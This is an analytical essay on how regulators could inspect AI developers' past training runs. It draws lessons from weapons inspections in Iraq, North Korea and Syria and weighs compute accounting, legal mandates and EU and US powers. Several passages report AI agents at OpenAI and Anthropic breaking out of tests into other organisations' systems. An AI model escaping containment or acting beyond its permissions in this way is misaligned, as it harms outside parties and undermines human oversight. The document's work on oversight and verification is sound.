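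Inspectors can answer part of this objection by testing claims that are specific enough to disprove, as they did with the claim about the aluminium tubes. In 2002 informants said that Iraq had replaced the generators in an underground power station near Mosul with nuclear equipment. The station was designed to pump cold water from the bottom of a reservoir up to a hilltop basin, then let it run back through turbines. Satellite images showed that the basin was cold in summer while the reservoir's surface was hot, so the pumps were still working. An AI inspectorate could reasonably refuse to act on a tip it cannot check, or to reopen a question without new information, though this would not satisfy a government that had already decided what the inspectors should find.

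Searches can also damage trust in the inspectors. UNSCOM let some of its missile inspectors plant sensing devices that had nothing to do with their mandate. Kelley thinks this ruined UNSCOM's reputation and led the UN to replace it. An AI company would similarly distrust inspectors who arrived without warning and copied everything.

### The case for assessing

An assessment can end, which gave South Africa a reason to cooperate. It got its broader conclusion and returned to ordinary inspections. A developer has less reason to volunteer information if it believes inspectors will keep searching no matter what it shows them. Assessment also seems better suited to working out how a model came to behave as it does, since no single file is likely to contain the answer. The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents in 2026 was mostly an assessment, because OpenAI already knew that its agents had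 carried out the attack and the investigators wanted to know how and why.

The obvious weakness of an assessment is that it needs the developer's cooperation. A developer can delay, lose records or provide too many to read. Inspectors can partly make up for this with information from other sources, as UNSCOM did by collecting information on Iraq's imports. Inspectors of an AI developer could ask its suppliers and utilities. But without the developer's help, they may be unable to explain the gaps they find, much as UNSCOM was.

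The other danger is that assessors accept a false account because it is consistent. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear facilities that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a large weapons programme elsewhere. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that this older inspection system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities because it concentrated on declared ones. Every weapons programme it missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb, but the inspections contributed little to this.

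The best reply is that assessors should ask from the start whether the developer's account is complete, and use sources the developer does not control. This would catch many false accounts, because the developer has to get the chips, power and staff for a hidden run from somewhere. It might still miss small amounts of hidden activity. Kelley reports, for example, that by 2012 the IAEA had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material in Iraq. Two years later, some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds were found in Mosul.

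Assessors may also become too close to the organizations they assess. Kelley says that between 1995 and 1998 the Action Team and the Iraqi office that dealt with it became allies, because each existed because of the other and incremental progress kept both in work. He also thinks the IAEA was less aggressive than UNSCOM because it expected to work with the Iraqis for years afterwards. A national AI regulator would have a similarly long relationship with the companies it assessed. It could rotate its staff or bring in outsiders for the more confrontational work.

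Assessment seems the better default for examining a developer's past, because most questions about training histories concern the way many things fit together. But a tidy account may still be incomplete, so assessors also need the power to search.

### A suspected run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose that in late 2026 a former employee tells a regulator that a developer secretly trained a large model in the autumn of 2024, using 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer denies it. At 40% utilisation, the run would have needed about 35 million H100-hours:

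5 × 10^25 ÷ (989 trillion × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 35 million

That is about 16,000 H100s for 90 days, drawing around 21 megawatts. If the developer had trained at 8 bits and reached 60% utilisation, it would have needed only 12 million chip-hours, or about 5,400 chips for the same period. Inspectors who want to rule out the run should use the lower figure.

If the employee names a building, searching it two years later may be the least useful step. Inspectors would learn more from the utility's readings for autumn 2024, which would show whether the site drew 7 to 21 megawatts for about three months. They would also look for scheduler logs of a job on thousands of chips, payments for the space, messages that mention the model's codename, and the model itself.

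A dense model with 500 billion parameters, trained on about 17 trillion tokens, would account for the suspected compute. Its weights would take up one terabyte at 16 bits, or about five with the optimiser state, so the only direct evidence of a run worth tens of millions of dollars could fit on a portable drive. If inspectors found such a checkpoint, its step count and the power readings would make the developer's denial very hard to believe. If they found nothing, the employee might have been mistaken, or the developer might have deleted the checkpoint, moved it, or trained the model in another building.

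An assessment would start with all the computing power the developer had in 2024. Say it had 50,000 H100s all year, which comes to 438 million chip-hours. The suspected run would have taken 8% of them, or 2.7% under the more efficient settings. Inspectors would match all 438 million hours to declared work, then check the result against electricity bills, cloud invoices and staff rosters. They should include rented chips, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some leading developers mainly rent their computing power.

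If the inspectors verified all but 10% of the chip-hours, about 44 million would remain unexplained, more than enough for the run. Leaving less than 2.7% unexplained would rule out the run on the chips they knew about, but few companies are likely to have records from 2024 that are good enough for that. The inspectors might do better by breaking down the unexplained chip-hours by site and month. If no site had more than, say, 5 million in any four-month period, the developer could not have done the run at a single site, even under the efficient settings. It could have split the run between sites, but that would have been harder, and more people would have known about it.

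Inspectors could also compare the developer's models with its declared runs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes doing this with secure chips that produce verifiable records. If every public model matches a reported run, none came from a hidden run, and the paper infers that a significant hidden run is unlikely. For a run in 2024, inspectors would have only ordinary records, so the match would be less certain. The inference is also weaker if the developer never meant to release the model, since it might have used the model internally or to generate training data for other models.

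| | Search of the named building | Assessment of the developer's 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What would support the tip | A matching checkpoint, job log or rise in power use | A gap of 12 million chip-hours or more at one place and time |
| Innocent explanations for that | The model came from a declared run, or a tenant used the power | Poor records, testing or unlogged idle time |
| What a clean result would leave open | The developer used another building or destroyed the evidence | The developer used chips or rented compute that inspectors don't know about, or mislabelled the run |

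The balance between the two methods changes with the developer's size. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess of fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined at the end of 2025. A developer with a third of 4 million would have nearly 12 billion chip-hours a year, and the suspected run would use only 0.3% of them, too little for inspectors to detect by assessing the totals. When investigating recent years at the largest developers, inspectors would therefore depend more on tips and on gaps at individual sites.

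### Letting a gap trigger a search

Most proposals for AI inspections include elements of both approaches, although researchers do not seem to have directly debated which should be the main aim when a developer's past is in question. They usually divide the problem by what inspectors check. Erben and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre, for example, has separate sections on verifying declared amounts of compute and on verifying that no runs are undeclared. Baker and colleagues' four claims follow a similar division.

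*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closest to a combined design. It borrows from chemical weapons inspections and proposes routinely collecting evidence from chip telemetry, cloud logs and audits of major data centres, along with challenge inspections at facilities suspected of exceeding a compute threshold. The routine evidence would presumably prompt many of the challenge inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is more cautious and would limit inspections to the largest clusters to protect trade secrets. Inspectors there might only check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs that someone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. These visits could make a developer's data more trustworthy, but they would not reveal an undeclared cluster.

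The IAEA now combines regular checks of the material and facilities that states declare with investigations of other sites when intelligence agencies or its own analysis give it a reason. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest version of this system. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because he also found at most a few known attempts to cheat the system, and undiscovered failures would not appear in the record.

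For AI, inspectors could assess the developer's accounts first and search wherever they found a gap large enough to hide a run. In the example, that would be about 12 million chip-hours, although a trigger at half that level would leave some room for error. They would start with the site and months where the gap occurred, a much better lead than a random visit, and could then ask the staff who worked there what the chips were used for. Kelley found that reports by the safety department of Iraq's programme were some of the best guides to it, because the department had to provide firefighters for every site. The people who maintained a developer's cooling systems or network might also know about all of its clusters, even if they had never heard of the model.

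The trigger would also produce false alarms. If a developer has ten sites and inspectors examine each site's accounts month by month, they will examine 120 sets of accounts a year. If 2% of these have large gaps for innocent reasons, inspectors would search an honest company two or three times a year.

The choice between searching for hidden activity and assessing what happened matters if a treaty limits the number of searches. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Inspectors needed to visit because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. AI inspectors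 allowed three searches could use most of them on false alarms. They might save some by asking for documents or an interview before deciding whether to visit.

A developer that knew the trigger could keep each gap just below it. Inspectors should therefore keep the exact trigger secret, watch for small gaps that add up, and run a few random searches. They would also need to act on credible tips without waiting for the accounts to show a gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal for four levels of assurance in AI audits, the highest of which combines surprise inspections, destructive tests of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who proposed it say this level isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible, so early inspectors will have to use a lower one.

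Any combined design has a timing problem, because an assessment gives the developer months to destroy what a later search would look for. If inspectors copied and sealed the most important records on the first day, as the French team did in Baghdad, they could search the copies later if the developer's accounts were inconsistent. If the former employee in the example said that the checkpoint was still on a particular server, inspectors would do better to retrieve it before asking for any accounts.

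## The legal powers and access that inspectors need

Inspectors need a right to copy a developer's logs on the first day, or to search a data centre after finding a gap in its accounts. That right comes from a mandate, the legal instrument that sets out what inspectors may examine, whom they may question and to whom they report. A mandate can be a treaty, a law, a UN resolution, a contract or an invitation. The outside investigators at OpenAI in 2026 had only an agreement with the company, so they could not answer some of the most interesting questions.

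### What a mandate has to settle

| Matter | What the mandate should specify |
|---|---|
| Subject | Which activities inspectors can look into, such as training, synthetic data generation and rented compute |
| Period | The earliest date they can ask about |
| Sites | Declared data centres only, or anywhere they suspect chips or records, including suppliers' premises |
| Documents | Which records the developer must hand over, and how quickly |
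| Interviews | Whom they can question, and whether a company lawyer or an official may sit in |
| Copying and sampling | Whether they can copy drives, checkpoints and code, and who picks the sample |
| Notice | How long the developer has between learning of a visit and opening the door |
| Duration | When the inspection ends, and who can extend it |
| Choice of inspectors | Who appoints them, and whether the developer or its government can reject any |
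| Confidentiality | Where inspectors keep what they copy, and who else may see it |
| Reporting line | Who receives the findings, and whether the developer can remove anything first |
| Refusal | What happens if the developer says no |

An inspection mandate can easily be too narrow. In Libya, inspectors found missile factories with furnaces that could have melted enough uranium for a weapon. Kelley reports that the IAEA put the factories on its inspection list but almost immediately removed them because they did not process nuclear material. The IAEA also missed a Malaysian company making centrifuge parts for Libya out of ordinary metal. A mandate that covered only training runs above a compute threshold would have similar gaps. Inspectors could not ask, for example, about a cluster that only generated synthetic data or a small fine-tuning job that removed a model's safeguards.

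Inspectors in Iraq could legally go anywhere at any time, but Kelley says they nearly always had to agree with the Iraqis on some times and places to get the work done. He thinks politicians can easily write blanket powers, but inspectors need a good deal of restraint in using them.

### Why the mandate must cover earlier years

Suppose a law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets inspectors check only what a developer's chips do from that day on. The developer secretly trained a large model in 2025 and now uses its chips to serve customers. It could answer every question about its present activity truthfully, and the inspectors would still have no right to see its electricity bills from 2025 or ask an engineer what she worked on that year. Even if they found the model's checkpoint, they could not demand the logs that would show when the developer trained it.

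A mandate that excludes training done before the law took effect can also lead inspectors to misjudge whether a rule covers a current model. Suppose a rule applies to models with more than 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training. A developer takes a model it trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP before the law took effect and trains it with another 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but inspectors who could count only the new training would find less than a third of that and wrongly conclude that the rule doesn't apply.

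The mandate therefore needs a starting date. One option is the day the developer began training the earliest ancestor of any model it still has. A fixed date, such as 1 January 2022, would be simpler, but a developer might then claim that any suspicious activity happened before that date.

Inspectors can ask about past conduct without anyone being punished for it, though developers will object to an investigation of things that were legal when they did them. South Africa refused to discuss its foreign suppliers with inspectors partly because the answers could have led to prosecutions of people and companies still in the country. A regulator could therefore offer immunity for any past training that a developer declares truthfully by a deadline, while keeping heavy penalties for false declarations. The regulator would lose some chances to punish violations, but would probably get more complete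 histories.

### Special inspections and North Korea

The IAEA mostly visits places that states have declared. If it needs to go elsewhere or see more information, it can call for a special inspection. Kelley finds only two cases in about 50 years, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993.

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, all in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant and analysed the dust. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the ratio of the two shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples pointed to several separations between 1989 and 1991, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had admitted. American satellite images also showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. Samples of the waste could have shown how much plutonium the plant had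 produced.

In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military facilities unrelated to its nuclear programme. The following month it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it later suspended. The IAEA referred the matter to the UN Security Council, which did not force North Korea to open the sites. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme but postponed the inspections, and the deal collapsed before they took place. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

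The IAEA had a legal right to visit, a specific question about the past and good physical evidence, but its inspectors still could not get in. An AI inspectorate could face the same problem if a developer's chip-hour accounts contradicted its declaration and the developer refused access with its government's backing.

Kelley concludes that the IAEA has effectively forfeited special inspections by not using them. It still has the legal right to demand one, but doing so now would amount to a public accusation and could start a major crisis. The IAEA instead arranges informal, voluntary "transparency visits". In February 2004 Kelley and another inspector went to Syria on such a visit, after the United States claimed that the IAEA was helping Syria to develop nuclear facilities. They settled the matter quietly and the United States did not repeat the claim. Such visits work well when a state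 wants to clear its name, but a state with something to hide can decline them.

### The Additional Protocol and challenge inspections

After its experiences in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can choose to join. Those that join must declare much more, including uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can normally visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also take environmental samples, which sometimes contain particles from work that ended years before. An AI inspectorate would need the right to copy old records at equally short notice.

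Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are more forceful. Any member state can request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The treaty's governing council can block a request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. It then has up to 108 hours to let them inside the site. While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles.

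These times may be short enough for chemical weapons, because it is hard to clean every trace of nerve agent from a factory in four and a half days. They would be too long for digital records, because a developer could delete a checkpoint in minutes, or send it elsewhere over a cable even while inspectors monitored the site's exits. An AI mandate would need to provide access within hours and ban all deletion from the moment the developer received notice.

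No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, and each year without one makes the first request look more hostile. Special inspections have a similar problem. An AI inspectorate could avoid this by using its strongest powers routinely from the start. If it chose a few developers by lot each year for short-notice visits, a visit would not imply suspicion. It should also be slow to waive powers that seem unnecessary, since one of Kelley's main lessons is that inspectors rarely regain powers they have given up.

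### Who should carry out the inspections

Two papers from an April 2026 research event on arms control and AI, run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, used the Centre's database of how treaties check compliance. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examined 99 mechanisms in treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the two states inspected each other in 95% of cases. In multilateral treaties, an international organisation carried out the inspections in 47% of cases. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) found that international organisations were responsible for 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenging a suspected violation, but only 21% of mechanisms overall.

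Andersson Sundén and colleagues' explanation is that two states can manage mutual inspections but dozens cannot easily coordinate them. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. This is plausible, but the data cover only what treaties contain. A challenge right that nobody has used counts the same as a monthly inspection, so we can't tell from the data which kind of inspector is better at catching violations.

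The two teams also recommend different starting points. Chennery and colleagues would begin with governments overseeing their own AI companies and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international organisation, modelled partly on the one that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when it detected unusual activity.

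Their most useful idea is probably an automatic trigger. They argue that states do not request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally, so an inspection should follow whenever the monitoring data cross a set threshold, without any state having to make an accusation. This would not guarantee access, since North Korea turned the IAEA away even when the agency itself made the request. For the years before monitoring began, the trigger would have to be something like a gap in the developer's old accounts.

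Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found a problem with recruitment. International weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas a senior machine-learning engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Few private employers compete for nuclear inspectors, but AI companies would be keen to hire good AI inspectors. Paying the 230 inspectors in Shavit's estimate $500,000 each would cost $115 million a year, which is small compared with what the industry spends on chips. But governments may be reluctant to pay inspectors several times as much as their ministers.

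Inspectors also need to be independent of the companies they inspect. A ban on working for an AI developer for, say, two years after leaving would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but would also discourage good engineers from applying. The chemical weapons inspectorate limits staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses expertise as a result. That would be a bad rule for AI inspectors to copy, because their work depends on remembering how a company trained its models five years ago.

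### What the EU can demand

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to ask about past training. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through four articles:

- Article 91 lets it demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, if the documents are not enough or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access to the model, including source code, and appoint outside experts.
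- Article 93 lets it tell the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 lets it fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do this for breaking the rules, refusing access or giving misleading answers.

Annex XI requires the documentation to include the number of parameters, the training methods, the origin of the data, the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission can therefore compare a declared compute figure with several of its inputs.

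These powers still leave large gaps for anyone reconstructing a training history. The documentation describes one model at a time, so a failed or hidden run may not appear anywhere. The Commission could try to demand an accounting of all of a developer's chips, but it would have to show why it needed this to assess compliance. The four articles also do not provide for searching premises or questioning staff. By contrast, the Commission's competition inspectors can enter a company's offices, copy its records, seal rooms and ask employees to explain documents.

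Developers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The Commission also lets them leave out information about old training data if it no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to recover, as long as they state and justify the gaps.

Models that never reach the market are even harder to inspect under the Act, because it exempts research and development before a model's release. A developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover a secret internal run, despite the duty to notify the Commission of large models.

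The Commission sent its first formal requests in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. The second set covers past training because these companies have to describe data they have already used, but a summary is much less useful than a list of the datasets in each run.

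On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reported that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, acknowledged that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had been filing reports as the Act requires, but she said these did not give the Commission a complete account.

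In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had still only asked for information. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and the courts agree, it would be in a stronger position to ask about training runs that never led to a public model.

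The Commission no longer has to wait for developers to offer access to models that the Act covers. Its power to demand access is untested, but this is still an improvement on its position a few months earlier. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that, as of May 2026, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without securing access, while OpenAI had offered access to one of its own models.

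### What American authorities can demand

The United States has no equivalent of Articles 91 and 92. Its authorities rely on reporting laws, general investigative powers and voluntary promises.

| Source of access | What it provides | Does it reach past training and compute? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Barely. A developer must add up a model's training compute to know whether the law applies, but does not have to submit its records |
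| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar documents, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Barely, for the same reason |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents, written answers and testimony about suspected unfair or deceptive conduct | Yes, where it bears on the suspected conduct |
| Senate committees | Documents and witnesses, by subpoena if necessary | Yes, where it bears on the committee's inquiry |
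| White House accord | A voluntary promise of internal controls and an outside auditor | Only if the auditor's contract includes it |
| Embedded evaluators | Access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outsiders | Only if the company agrees |

The FTC probably has the most useful of these powers. In September 2026 one of its officials confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. In a 2021 settlement with the agency, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. If an AI company told customers that it did not train on their data, the FTC could demand records to check the claim. It could not as easily demand a full account of the company's chips, because secretly using a lot of compute is not in itself unfair or deceptive.

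In September, Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face. A Senate committee can ask about almost anything related to possible legislation, and witnesses who lie to it risk prosecution. But senators have few technical staff, and enforcing a subpoena against an unwilling company can take longer than the inquiry. Virkkunen told reporters that several US states were investigating too.

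Congress may add to the reporting duties. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, describe two bills from the summer of 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models that a company never releases, including any that can substantially speed up AI research. These reports would give the government some idea of what developers had built in private, and an investigator could later compare them with a company's account of the same period. But as Fist and colleagues describe the bills, neither would send anyone to inspect the underlying records.

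Under a voluntary arrangement, an evaluator who works inside a company every day might learn more about its training runs than a regulator would from a written answer. But the company decides what the evaluator sees, and the evaluator has no legal remedy if the company responds to uncomfortable questions by withdrawing access.

### Proposed treaties and the US-China dialogue

A draft agreement that MIRI published in 2025 offers an example of a much stronger mandate. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and require states to move any cluster of more than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. A new technical body would track chips and check what they were used for, and suspected violations could lead to challenge inspections.

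The cluster limit is low because the compute limit is low. Sixteen H100s running constantly at 40% utilisation would perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so a group of chips just small enough to escape monitoring would need five years to reach the compute limit. But universities and small companies have many such groups, and finding them all would require far more intrusive powers than any existing law provides. The draft also deals mainly with future activity. It would investigate the past chiefly to find out where chips went after their sale, whereas establishing a full training history would also require access to old logs, code and staff.

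There is no sign that the United States and China are close to agreeing on anything of this kind. The two governments' September statements on their new dialogue, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits but do not mention inspection. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen later that month, Trump said they both wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

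By December 2026, the public record of the talks contained no proposal for either country to inspect the other's developers. The incident channel might eventually create some demand for such inspections. If one side reported that an escaped agent had come from a certain model, the other would want to know how that model was trained and whether similar ones existed, but at present it could only ask. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on what was serious enough to pass on. Both would also need technical staff to run the channel.

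### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to be wary of inspectors. A training method that saves a tenth of the compute on a large run could be worth tens of millions of dollars, and an engineer might be able to describe it in a few sentences. Model weights are even more valuable, and somebody could carry them out on a portable drive. An inspector might also later work for a competitor, or already be working for a foreign intelligence service. UNSCOM planted sensing devices in Iraq, which gives developers further reason for concern.

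Governments have similar worries about data centres that also do military or intelligence work. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, meaning that the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may make it less secure.

Fist and colleagues think commercial and geopolitical concerns about publishing information on AI progress are manageable, because most leading companies in the United States and China probably already know the general technical facts. They make an exception for recent breakthroughs, and do not want the law to force companies to publish their science. Their argument is stronger for old training runs. A method from 2023 is likely to be common knowledge by now, and OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3 in 2020, so a regulator could reasonably demand more detail about older runs than newer ones. However, customers' data would still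 be sensitive, as would the parts of an old recipe that a developer still uses.

Inspectors also need somewhere safe to keep what they collect. When Libya gave up drawings of a nuclear bomb, the IAEA refused to take physical possession because it had no procedures for protecting them. The drawings went to secure stores in Britain and the United States, although they remained the IAEA's property. An AI inspectorate that could not protect a frontier model's weights should not take a copy of them. It could leave a copy in a sealed store at the developer's site and keep only a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights.

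### Managed access and information barriers

Managed access is an agreed set of limits on what inspectors see, to protect secrets while letting inspectors answer their question. During a challenge inspection, a chemical company can put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It can also let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of showing them every room. If the company restricts access, its government must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

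Inspectors at an AI developer might count chips in racks whose cabling is covered. They could read job logs that list each job's time, owner and number of chips but replace project names with codes, then pick 50 jobs to see in full. They might examine code only on the company's computers, with no way to copy it. Each restriction should come with an alternative. If a company will not show inspectors a training script, for instance, it could rerun part of the job while they measure how much compute it uses.

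An information barrier is a machine that checks secret information for inspectors without revealing it to them. The best-known attempt to build one was the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 on ways to verify cuts in nuclear material from weapons. The IAEA needed to confirm that a sealed container held such material, but its inspectors came from many countries and had no security clearance, and they could have learned how to design a bomb from a detailed measurement. Engineers therefore built instruments that would measure the contents, compare the result with agreed criteria, and show the inspectors only whether the container passed.

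The state that owned the material had to trust that the instrument would not leak the measurement, and the inspectors had to trust that it would not show a pass for an empty container. The participants declared the project a success in 2002 but never put it into practice. According to Kelley, the loopholes might have been acceptable between Russia and the United States, but the risk of revealing weapon designs to inspectors from states without nuclear weapons was too great.

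A similar barrier could work for a narrow question about training. A sealed computer could read a developer's logs and checkpoints, calculate the compute used, and report only whether the run was below 10^26 FLOP. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified for private calculations of this kind. This arrangement would be easier to agree on than access to the logs for a rival's inspectors, but somebody would still have to show that the logs are genuine and complete.

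Barriers are much less suitable for open-ended investigations, because both sides must agree in advance on what the machine will check. The inspectors in South Africa could explain the stray uranium at the explosives site because they were free to trace its source. An instrument that showed only a pass or a fail would have left them with an alarming result and no way to follow it up. An AI mandate could use barriers for routine checks on compute, and give a few cleared inspectors the right to see the underlying records when a check fails.

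## How strong the evidence must be for a finding

Once inspectors have copied a developer's records, they must decide what finding the records support. They might report an anomaly, an unresolved question, a false declaration or a violation, and each requires different evidence. Suppose a developer declares that one of its data centres ran no large jobs in a particular month.

| Finding | What the inspectors discover | What they have to establish |
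|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | The building drew 25 megawatts all month | The meter was accurate, and the declared work doesn't account for the electricity |
| Unresolved question | The developer says it was testing new chips but has no logs of the tests | They asked for an explanation and could neither confirm nor disprove it |
| False declaration | A checkpoint and job logs from a month-long training run | The run took place there, and the developer left it out |
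| Violation | The run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer never told the regulator | The law required the developer to report such a run, and was already in force |

A false declaration about a training run isn't always a violation, because the law might not have covered the run. It could also be a mistake, so to show that the developer lied, inspectors would need evidence of what the people who signed the declaration knew, such as a message discussing whether to mention the run.

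### Syria's chemical declaration

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, spent more than a decade on a Syrian declaration that it could neither accept nor fully disprove. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). An international operation destroyed them, but from 2014 inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. They eventually listed 26 outstanding issues, and Bashar al-Assad's government amended the declaration 20 times without satisfying them (Global Issues, *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile*, 2025).

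For years the OPCW said that Syria's chemical weapons declaration could not "be considered accurate and complete". Its inspectors could show that parts of the declaration were wrong or unsupported, but not what the true account was, so the OPCW's position was not a finding that Syria had a hidden stockpile. Russia's delegate could therefore still tell the Security Council in December 2023 that Syria had fully met its obligations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*.

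Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors into places they had never seen. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, which established that the original declaration was false. The OPCW's report from that month, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), also contains much less certain findings. Nineteen of the 26 issues with the declaration were still open. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army was investigating. Four of the sites that inspectors had visited "could be declarable", but the inspectors did not yet know enough to be sure.

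The discovery of the bombs suggests that the inspectors were right to be cautious. They had said that nobody should rely on the declaration, without claiming to know what was missing. But this caution left Assad's government and its allies about ten years in which to dismiss the gaps as paperwork. Some disagreement continued even after the bombs were found. In UN News' *Syria*, Britain's delegate called them further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world, while Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame.

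The penalties followed a different timetable from the evidence. In 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did neither, and in 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights. The council restored them in July 2026, and Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) describes this as a reward for cooperation. Syria had corrected its declaration the month before, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions. But in May the OPCW had reported that Syria had not completed any of the steps the member states originally demanded. The member states had since allowed the council to consider partial progress.

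The declaration may still be incomplete. In early November 2026, inspectors identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA (*منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*).

### The standards in use

A separate OPCW team investigated who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council* (Oñate, 2023) presents the team's findings on the town of Douma, where 43 people died on 7 April 2018. The team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings. Oñate, who led the team, said that international fact-finding bodies consistently use this standard. It is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction, and there is no agreed percentage of certainty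 for meeting it.

The team had to consider Syria and Russia's claim that rebels had staged the attack. It reviewed more than 19,000 files, statements from 66 witnesses and data from 70 samples. The samples contained by-products that only a large release of chlorine gas would explain, which ruled out household bleach. Anyone staging the attack would also have had to reproduce how gas spreads through two buildings, without knowing where inspectors would later take samples. A finding on "reasonable grounds" can therefore rest on strong evidence.

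Oñate's team had no authority to make a final finding that Syria had broken the convention. That was up to the member states and the courts. Nuclear inspections work in much the same way. In June 2025, the IAEA's governing board, rather than its inspectors, found Iran in breach of its obligations.

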